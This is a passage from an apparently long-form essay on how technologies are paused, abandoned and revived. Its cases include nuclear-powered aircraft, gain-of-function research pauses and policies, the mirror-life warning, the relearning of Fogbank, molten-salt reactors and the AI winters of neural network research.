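The Soviet nuclear aircraft did not exist. Garthoff (2016), in *The Swallow and Caspian Sea Monster vs. the Princess and the Camel*, traces the story to the Bounder, a real Soviet bomber prototype with ordinary engines, which did not fly until October 1959. Garthoff, who worked for the CIA at the time of the report, concludes that someone invented most of the rest to build support for the American programme. Eisenhower denied the report within ten days. The following year John McCone, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that he knew of nobody in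 the government with reliable information about a Soviet nuclear aircraft.

In June 1958, before the magazine's report, Air Force intelligence officers recorded their belief that a Soviet nuclear engine could already be in flight tests. They dissented from eight of the 11 national intelligence estimates that discussed the subject, each time expecting faster Soviet progress than the other agencies did. Garthoff finds that the official estimates of the Soviet programme followed the fortunes of the American one more closely than any evidence from the Soviet Union. While the American programme lasted, its supporters were reluctant to give up their belief in a Soviet rival, because it helped to justify the programme.

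This fear kept the programme alive for about three more years but brought it no closer to a flight. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, members of the Joint Committee cited the launch in an appeal to Eisenhower for a faster programme. Eisenhower refused to speed up the first flight, but according to Garthoff the alarm helped supporters block the attempt to cancel the programme in 1958. The magazine story achieved less. One senator claimed that Congress would give Eisenhower all the money needed to fly an American nuclear aircraft, according to the Canadian museum organisation Ingenium. But the Pentagon did not reverse its decision of the previous month against flight testing.

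The Soviet Union did have a programme, and an American test flight had helped to revive it. Soviet intelligence learned of an NB-36H flight in December 1955 and took it as a step towards a nuclear bomber, which spurred Soviet scientists on. Each country was now treating the other's experiments as a reason to continue its own.

### Leaving a race first

Kennedy cancelled the American programme without an agreement and without knowing how far the Soviets had got. Their programme was still running. In the summer of 1961, a few months after the cancellation, a converted Tu-95 bomber nicknamed the Swallow flew with a reactor on board. Like the NB-36H, it did not use the reactor for thrust.

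Soviet leaders then cancelled their own programme. They had found the shielding problem too great and, like the Americans, they had working long-range bombers and ballistic missiles. Two rival governments with very different politics gave up the same aircraft in the same year, which suggests that the decision did not depend much on who was president. The cases aren't fully independent, because the Soviet programme was partly a response to the American one. But Garthoff attributes the Soviet decision to the aircraft's own difficulties and doubts about its cost, and does not mention relief that the Americans had stopped.

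That November the Soviet defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a false story that the Soviet Union had successfully tested a nuclear-powered bomber based on the Bounder. There is no sign that anyone carried out the plan, but the proposal shows how a country that has stopped developing a technology can gain by persuading its rival to continue.

The United States could leave the race first because losing would have done it little harm. Even if the Soviet Union had built the bomber, American missile submarines would have been no easier to find. The Pentagon had been ready since 1958 to wait out the propaganda if a Soviet nuclear aircraft flew around the world. In terms of Katja Grace's two-player game, being the only one to build had become worth less than it cost, and in that situation a player does better to hold back whatever the other does. So a government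 can withdraw from a race alone once it no longer thinks winning is worth the cost. The case offers much less hope where both sides still think that winning would be decisive.

### A missile without a crew

The United States abandoned the crewed nuclear bomber in 1961, but no ground test had disproved the principle that a reactor can heat air to propel an aircraft. Kennedy moved the research on high-temperature reactors and materials to the AEC's budget, and some of the same people continued it there with some of the same equipment. Molten-salt reactors, which dissolve their fuel in a hot liquid salt, also grew out of the Oak Ridge experiment.

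A nuclear-powered missile needs no heavy shielding for a crew and does not have to land with a radioactive engine. Russia has been developing one called Burevestnik. In August 2021, Lewis used satellite radar images to identify launch preparations on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic (*Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, 2021). Two years later, President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test, though many Western experts had doubts about the weapon (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023).

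The evidence is better for a launch on 21 October 2025, when a missile took off from the same islands and flew in loops for hours. Both Russian and Western sources say that a small reactor powered it. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since worked out how the engine probably functions. If they are right, this was the first nuclear-powered aircraft to fly, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). One analyst told NPR that it was "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that both aircraft Russia uses to track such missiles arrived on Novaya Zemlya in August 2026, a possible sign of another test.

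Russia still has ballistic missiles, which can reach the same targets as Burevestnik faster and without a reactor on board. Work on the nuclear bomber ended for the same reason, but Russia, Burevestnik's only sponsor, has decided to fund it anyway.

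## Gain-of-function experiments, mirror life and researchers who held back

The engineers who designed the supersonic airliner and the nuclear bomber had little say in whether the work ended, but biologists have sometimes had much more. They have agreed to halt their own experiments on recombinant DNA and on influenza, and some have given up trying to build mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. If researchers can stop a technology by declining to work on it, these cases should provide evidence of that.

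### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off some kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until scientists understood the hazards better. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying viral genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines along those lines in 1976, and the work resumed.

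Researchers started this halt, and a funder set the terms for ending it. Berg and the others had never proposed giving up the technique, which became the basis of the biotechnology industry. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the moratorium. They were still in place in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and set lighter requirements for low-risk research.

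### What counts as gain of function

Geneticists may use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The U.S. government (2014) used almost the same definition, which would include altering a bacterium so that it makes insulin.

The public dispute is about a much smaller group of experiments, those that could make a dangerous pathogen more contagious or deadly. Because "gain-of-function research" has both meanings, a rule against it might affect a few laboratories or a large part of microbiology, depending on how officials word the rule. In 2025 NIH decided that the rule sometimes applied to studies of how tuberculosis bacteria come to resist antibiotics, though scientists who do such studies may not expect it to.

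### The influenza pause of 2012

By late 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, to make it more contagious. On 20 December the US government, advised by its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, without details that could help someone repeat the work. A month later leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

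Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose work had caused the alarm, helped to organise the pause. They promoted the idea with Paul Keim, who chaired the advisory board, and based it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Such halts are very rare. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) could identify only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, which began in 1974.

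The 60-day pause lasted a year because the researchers extended it while governments reviewed safety conditions. By October 2012 its organisers were arguing, in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), that some countries had met those conditions and that scientists with permission should resume work. In January 2013 a group of 40 scientists declared the pause over. They wrote that researchers with approval had a "public-health responsibility" to resume, and Kawaoka said that "not doing the research is really putting us in danger" (WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013)).

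The researchers restarted at different times. Under the letter's terms, scientists were to wait in any country that had not yet decided on its rules, chiefly the United States, but could begin at once in the European Union, Canada and China. Of the researchers studying how H5N1 spreads through the air between mammals, only Fouchier could announce an imminent return, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self imposed moratorium*. Kawaoka, who depended on US government grants, had to wait for the government to finish its guidelines.

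The pause shows that researchers can stop a line of work without a law, even when they have money and results. It probably helped that so few laboratories did these experiments, since a handful of people could agree by letter and would soon have noticed anyone who cheated. But the researchers paused so that they could continue the work later. The request to the journals had already put them under pressure from the government, and a pause gave them time to head off something stricter. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, the scientists wrote that they had used the time to explain the benefits of the research and the protections around it.

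### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave recent safety incidents at government laboratories as the reason. One involved anthrax and another bird flu. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, the decision surprised many researchers, but Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a persistent critic of the experiments, called it "really excellent news".

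The pause covered only work on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses (the last two cause severe respiratory disease), and only projects that officials could reasonably expect to make those viruses more harmful or more able to spread between mammals through the air. Testing natural viruses and tracking flu outbreaks could generally continue. The U.S. government stopped affected work that it funded through contracts, but it asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

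NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. The final number was 21, of which ten eventually received funding through exemptions and 11 got no exemption, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government had expected a new policy to take a year, but its advisory board did not finish its recommendations until June 2016, after commissioning a 1,000-page risk assessment. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years.

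Because the pause worked through grants, it applied to work abroad that used American government money but not to privately funded laboratories in the United States. Fouchier, in the Netherlands, had won approval for further bird flu studies before the pause, but had to put them on hold and hoped to resubmit them once it ended. During the earlier voluntary pause, Fouchier had been free to restart before American colleagues.

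The three-year funding pause delayed the field, but the researchers were still there, with their skills and interest intact, when the money returned. Kawaoka's group spent part of the pause on related questions that it could study without live virus. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that when the pause ended, Kawaoka said the group would propose the experiments it had been unable to do. The microbiologist Paul Duprex said that colleagues' work had been left in limbo and that a great deal of time had been spent justifying it.

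### Whether the experiments are worth the risk

In 2017 a review system replaced the pause. A panel at the US health department had to examine proposals for experiments that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a virus or other microbe made more contagious or more harmful and able to cause a pandemic. Researchers had to meet eight criteria, including showing that they could work safely, that the potential benefits justified the risks, and that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

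Lipsitch found a weakness in that last requirement. Suppose a scientist asks whether one particular strain of bird flu could easily evolve to spread between mammals. Only a dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty, so the proposal will always meet the requirement. Yet the answer may be of little use, because the strains found in nature differ from one another. A panel therefore has to ask how much anyone needs the answer, as well as whether there is a safer way to find it.

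Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the framework gave too little detail about how officials would weigh risks against benefits, and he wanted to see it working before the pause ended. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, thought the framework would simply make an existing process more regular. Both may have been right, because a formal review can still approve nearly everything.

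The deeper disagreement is about what the experiments are for. Defenders of the work point out that flu viruses mutate constantly, so a dangerous change may appear in nature whether or not anyone studies it first. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the biosecurity advisory board, said "Nature is the ultimate bioterrorist". Defenders also argue that scientists who know which changes to look for can recognise a threat sooner and prepare drugs or vaccines.

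Critics reply that the experiments have done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic and might cause one. Lipsitch worried more about human error than broken equipment. A laboratory worker who becomes infected without knowing it can leave the building. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, also doubted that the benefits outweighed the harm.

The two sides can agree that an accident is unlikely and still disagree about the research. Suppose a programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Its expected death toll is 10 million ÷ 10,000, or 1,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers of this kind the programme has to save many lives to be worth running. A virologist who expects it to improve vaccines for a billion people will think it easily does, while someone who expects a few journal articles will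 not. A good safety record can't settle the disagreement, because even a programme this risky would most likely run for decades without an accident.

Critics have made the same kind of argument about searching for viruses in the wild, warning that identifying the most dangerous ones would also help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. After these warnings, the US Agency for International Development ended DEEP VZN, a programme to find unknown viruses in animals. Here too, the funder rather than the scientists collecting the samples stopped the work.

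In May 2024 the Biden administration published new rules for risky research, with more attention to extinct pathogens and to diseases of plants and animals. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus because he found them clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the public would learn about individual projects. A year later President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace the rules.

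### The 2025 order and the grants it stopped

On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". It applies to projects that could have "significant societal consequences" and involve at least one of seven listed outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to useful treatments. The order required agencies to end funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Jay Bhattacharya, the new director of NIH, said at the signing that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" (Reason, 2025).

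In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said the agency would accept no requests for exceptions. According to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by late July, and a senior NIH official had sent the White House a list of 172 more that it might suspend.

| | Pause of October 2014 | Suspension of June 2025 |
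|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin that met the definition |
| Work halted | 21 projects | More than 40 awards by late July 2025 |
| Exceptions | 10 projects | NIH accepted no requests |
| Expected to last | 12 months | Until a new policy, due in September 2025 |
| Lasted | 38 months | Still in force in late July 2026 |

Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the clause about resistance to treatment. The group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs, persists despite treatment or evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken it. It also cited a Washington Post report that the official had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after NIH reviewers had judged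 them safe. The group advocates for this research, but it makes a good case that the suspension reached well beyond the experiments that had alarmed people in 2012. Tuberculosis already infects millions of people a year, so a study of drug resistance doesn't create a new threat the way a more contagious bird flu would.

Forty organisations, led by ASM (formerly the American Society for Microbiology), complained in a letter to NIH that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM 2025). Critics of gain-of-function research were also unhappy. By September 2025 the deadline for the new policy had passed, and Reason found signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. An overly broad rule can stop other work without stopping the work it was mainly meant to stop.

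The counts of suspended awards don't measure how many people lost their jobs or left virology. A scientist whose grant stops may find other money or switch subjects, and some will do so before any suspension. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government's rules are "intended to put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research. If so, the largest effect would be on proposals that nobody writes, which are the hardest to count.

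### The policy of July 2026

The new policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might qualify can be funded only after an independent body has reviewed it and the scientists have planned changes to keep it from qualifying. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of future federal life-science funding. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on the possible consequences of the research.

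There is a good reason for the change, since a list can be out of date as soon as someone makes a new virus. But scientists may disagree for months about consequences, whereas they can check a list quickly. Lipsitch, who wants tighter controls, thought officials could apply the wording too loosely or too strictly. ASM argued that the country should fund safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

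NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the government had set up the review body, due within 90 days (in October), and issued detailed guidance, due within 120 days (in November).

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) cannot stop such research nationwide. According to a footnote, that would take a new law. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may count against them if they apply for funds later. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) had already described this gap. Federal policy generally did not cover privately funded work, apart from rules on possessing and moving certain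 dangerous agents.

In both 2014 and 2025, the US government acted mainly as a funder, much as Bill Clinton did with cloning in 1997. That gave it great influence, because academic virology has few other funders as large. It would have much less influence over a field whose largest laboratories earned their own revenue or drew on private investors.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so many of the defences of people, animals and plants might fail against such a bacterium.

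In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms in the "absence of compelling evidence for reassurance" (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Some had spent years working towards mirror life. Two of the 38, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that scientists could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years.

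Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a workshop of the US National Academies, recalled two earlier warnings about mirror life. A letter in *Science* in 1992 warned that it would resist attack from ordinary life, and *Wired* made a similar point in 2010. Neither warning stopped the work. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who considered the question assumed that mirror organisms would hardly interact with normal life and would therefore be harmless. Many of the researchers working towards mirror organisms signed the 2024 article after a longer discussion of the risks. A detailed argument from colleagues who understood the work seems to have changed their minds, and no accident was needed to persuade them.

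The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they will not support attempts to create mirror life, and that the scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Scientists have discussed the risks at venues including the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester, and the US National Academies published the proceedings of their workshop as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). A German commission independently examined the 2024 analysis. The US policy of July 2026 then counted the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which barred federal money for it. As with recombinant DNA, researchers held back before a government funder acted, but this time the funder prohibited the work instead of setting conditions for resuming it.

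A critic named Perrin said the analysis behind the warning needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, the many things a microbe needs to cause disease, and the drugs that might work against mirror bacteria (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). These objections are reasonable, and the *Science* article allows for them, because its recommendation would lapse if someone produced convincing evidence of safety. However, producing some of that evidence might require building part of what the article says should not be built.

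### Why mirror life was easier to give up

Fouchier and Kawaoka had laboratories, grants and experiments under way, and they believed that the work could save lives. Stopping for good would have meant giving up a career to do something they thought would make the world less safe. Scientists interested in mirror life had much less to lose. The field was small and lightly funded, and its goal was at least a decade away. They could move to other problems in synthetic biology without abandoning a product or dismissing a large team.

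They also had little reason to fear that a rival would gain by carrying on. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, and that leading scientists in China, Europe and the United States agree that nobody should make them. If you expect an organism to be useless to its owner and dangerous to everyone, someone else's plan to build it is alarming but gives you no reason to build it first. In Katja Grace's two-player game, this is the case in which holding back is better whatever the other player does.

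Mirror life is therefore a good example of researchers changing their minds in time, but it has not yet been a hard test of restraint, because they gave up something that none of them could yet do. The geoengineering taboo also began when hardly anyone worked on the subject, and it weakened once a prominent scientist decided that the research was worth doing. A similar change of view about mirror life would matter more in 2040, if by then a well-equipped laboratory could build a mirror cell in a year.

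Before then, researchers may also have to give up more in order to hold back. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune reaction, so they might make good drugs. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch for unrelated reasons. Progress in both areas brings a mirror cell closer. According to Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers judged in March 2026 that mirror life was becoming easier to make, and noted that laboratories had already produced some of its basic parts, such as enzymes.

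This is why some proposals go beyond asking people not to build a complete mirror organism. Slides from a National Academies workshop suggest monitoring purchases of short strands of mirror DNA and preventing anyone from making mirror genomes. Chemists who work on mirror molecules as medicines would then have to accept limits on research they value, and some of them will have patients, investors and competitors to think about.

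## Why abandoned technologies often come back

The virologists who paused their bird flu experiments could restart almost immediately because they had kept their laboratories and skills. A longer pause should be harder to reverse, since people retire, factories close and nobody trains successors. How much do people have to forget before a dormant technology is dead, and anyone who wanted it would have to reinvent it?

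### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost, although many people assume that it will always exist and that disarmament could therefore never last. The physics in textbooks would survive, but building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and never fully write down. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this skill to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but very few can explain. If designers stopped work and died without training anyone, their skill would be lost, and a later government's task would be closer to reinventing the bomb than to following a recipe.

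The physicists who built the first atomic bomb badly underestimated how much practical work it would take. The original plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Countries that tried to copy the result also struggled. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. A lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country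 that the war had wrecked, and documents could not have removed the need for that work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that a government that rearmed would know from the start that the task was possible, might find some of the skills in other industries, and might settle for a cruder weapon. They therefore compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows rearmament and gives other countries time to notice. For disarmament to last, governments would also have to control nuclear materials and believe they were safer without the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends these conditions to institutions and to what the weapons mean to people.

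Skill can also fade without anyone deciding to give it up. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958, and some senior designers left. Veterans later recalled that younger staff came to trust their computer models too much. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on warheads.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

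The United States later had something close to a test of this question. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of its 1980s production process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The old production buildings were also gone, except for a small pilot plant.

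NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA diverted the pilot plant's money to other warheads. NNSA had also considered an easier substitute in 2000. It dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, even though it had warned against that assumption in its own review of an earlier warhead.

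In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. A crash programme called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for such a complex material would have had trouble, and that the retirements had only added to the difficulty. It had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and considered the new material at least as good as the old.

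Both accounts agree that losing experienced people did some damage, but they disagree about how much. GAO's own findings suggest that poor management caused much of the rest, since the warhead and the opening of the plant were delayed by almost exactly the same amount, about a year. The overrun was also less than 3 per cent of the $2.7 billion that NNSA had estimated for the whole W76 programme in 2006. The delay and the overrun understate the effect of the lost knowledge, because the schedule already allowed two years for relearning. Still, the loss amounted to friction, since a rich customer that badly wanted the material got it back within a decade, with few records and hardly any of the original makers.

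### The molten-salt reactor

The molten-salt reactor had the opposite problem. Its developers left excellent records, but for decades nobody with enough money wanted it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory first developed this reactor, which has its fuel dissolved in molten salt, for the nuclear-powered bomber, then turned to civilian electricity in 1956. Its main test reactor ran from June 1965 until December 1969. It produced 8 megawatts of heat instead of the intended 10 because the engineers had miscalculated how well the heat would transfer, according to *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (MacPherson, 1985). MacPherson, who directed the programme until 1960, thought the experiment had shown that the reactor was practical.

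By then the Atomic Energy Commission was committed to a different design, the fast breeder, which is cooled by liquid metal. In 1972 Oak Ridge asked for $350 million over 11 years to build a demonstration plant, when the fast breeder programme was heading for about $400 million a year. The commission refused and in January 1973 told Oak Ridge to stop work on its own design. Krause (1973), in *Molten Salt*, reported that the decision ended a $5 million-a-year programme with about 100 people directly connected to it, some of whom had expected this since 1967. The government reinstated the work a year later and shut it down for good in 1976.

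MacPherson blamed politics. He said the fast breeder brought money to many parts of the country, whereas only people in Oak Ridge really understood the molten-salt design. But he was a participant, and there were also technical worries. The reactor's alloy became brittle under radiation and developed tiny cracks, and radioactive tritium could pass through hot metal and escape. MacPherson says Oak Ridge later found ways to deal with all of these problems, though nobody had tried them in a large plant. Ramana (2022), in *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, maintains that the reactors are still trouble today. The funder withdrew before anyone could find out whether a power station would work, so the design was never shown to be a failure.

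Oak Ridge had published 36 progress reports and many technical papers, and in 1985 MacPherson wrote that this knowledge was available to any group that wanted it. China began a project to use it in 2011. "The US left its research publicly available, waiting for the right successor," said Xu Hongjie, who led the project at the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

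| | Oak Ridge | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian programme began | 1956 | 2011 |
| Construction began | 1962 | 2018 |
| First sustained chain reaction | June 1965 | October 2023 |
| Heat output | 8 megawatts | 2 megawatts |

The Chinese team took 12 years to start up a reactor a quarter as powerful as one that Oak Ridge had built in nine. The comparison is a little unfair, because Oak Ridge had already done about six years of aircraft work. The Chinese builders also reportedly finished in August 2021 but did not receive an operating licence until June 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*. Still, the published reports don't seem to have saved much time, which is what MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict.

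Besides the old reports, the team had help from Oak Ridge, which began working with the Shanghai institute in December 2011, according to Physics Today's *China-US partnership may produce advanced nuclear reactors by 2030* (2015). Accounts of the Chinese success rarely mention this collaboration, according to a complaint in the Foreign Service Journal (2026). The old reactor had shut down 42 years earlier, so few of the Americans involved can have operated it, but they could still help newcomers understand the reports. The Chinese project also had many people to train. Xu said that the team had grown from a few dozen to more than 400, and an earlier count put it at 700.

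The reactor reached full power in June 2024. That October its operators added thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into uranium fuel, and in November 2025 the institute announced that the conversion had worked. Oak Ridge's reactor ran on uranium that had been made from thorium elsewhere, so the new reactor has done something the original did not. The revival hasn't yet produced a power station. In 2015 the institute hoped to have commercial reactors by 2030, but its present goal is a 100-megawatt demonstration plant around 2035, and a 10-megawatt reactor should come first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that builders had already broken ground on the smaller reactor, but 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) still described it as planned in October 2026.

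### Neural networks after 1969

Researchers and funders have withdrawn from AI several times, in periods known as AI winters. The most instructive withdrawal was from neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed an early kind called the perceptron in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do.

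A small example gives the flavour. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies the first by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The unit is supposed to switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires:

- both inputs 0, unit off: *t* is at least 0
- only the first input 1, unit on: *a* is greater than *t*
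- only the second input 1, unit on: *b* is greater than *t*
- both inputs 1, unit off: *a* + *b* is no greater than *t*

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, and *t* isn't negative, then their sum is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will find weights that work.

A network with another layer of units between input and output can do the task easily. But in 1969 researchers had no widely known method of training the extra layer, and Minsky and Papert presented their view as a guess, writing of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in a 1996 history of the controversy that the field nonetheless came to treat the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran links this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming explicit rules and symbols, whose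 leaders had gained authority and control over funds.

The technology therefore seemed a failure to many of the people who left. They were wrong, and that kind of mistake can keep people away only until someone shows that the technology works.

A few researchers kept working on neural networks, often under other names such as psychology or signal processing. Among them were Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1972 Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh, under a supervisor who had lost faith in them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a way of training the extra layers. The program repeatedly measures the error in its output, works backwards to find how much each connection contributed, and adjusts every connection slightly.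 Paul Werbos had described the idea in a 1974 thesis. With more people in the field, somebody would probably have taken it up sooner, and the 12-year delay may be the clearest effect of the withdrawal.

### The Lighthill report and expert systems

Britain's funders withdrew from AI more broadly. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill found that AI had nowhere produced "the major impact that was then promised". One reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step faces ten billion sequences after ten steps, so methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones.

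Support for AI research in Britain shrank, and the field survived at only a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Hinton went to California because he found little interest in neural networks at home. The British government increased its support again in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a large investment in computing that included AI. It was responding to Japan, which had announced an ambitious plan for intelligent computers and seemed to be getting ahead.

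Customers withdrew next. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each computer order needed. These systems could be very useful, but somebody had to keep the rules up to date, and the systems coped badly with cases the rules didn't cover. Many firms ran them on expensive computers built for Lisp, then the main AI programming language. Around 1987 the market for those computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could run the same software for less.

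The hardware was therefore superseded, while disappointment with the software led to something closer to withdrawal. Rule-based programs remained in use inside ordinary business software, but they never regained their central place in AI research, mainly because systems that learn from data came to do much of the same work better.

### How neural networks returned

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when many researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and had a tidier mathematical theory. But the work never stopped completely, and banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques.

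In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) backed a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme was small by the standards of the field and didn't need to be larger, because universities already paid most of the members' salaries. CIFAR could spend its money on bringing them together to swap ideas and train students. Keeping a few theorists at work after most others have left a field costs far less than keeping a reactor team.

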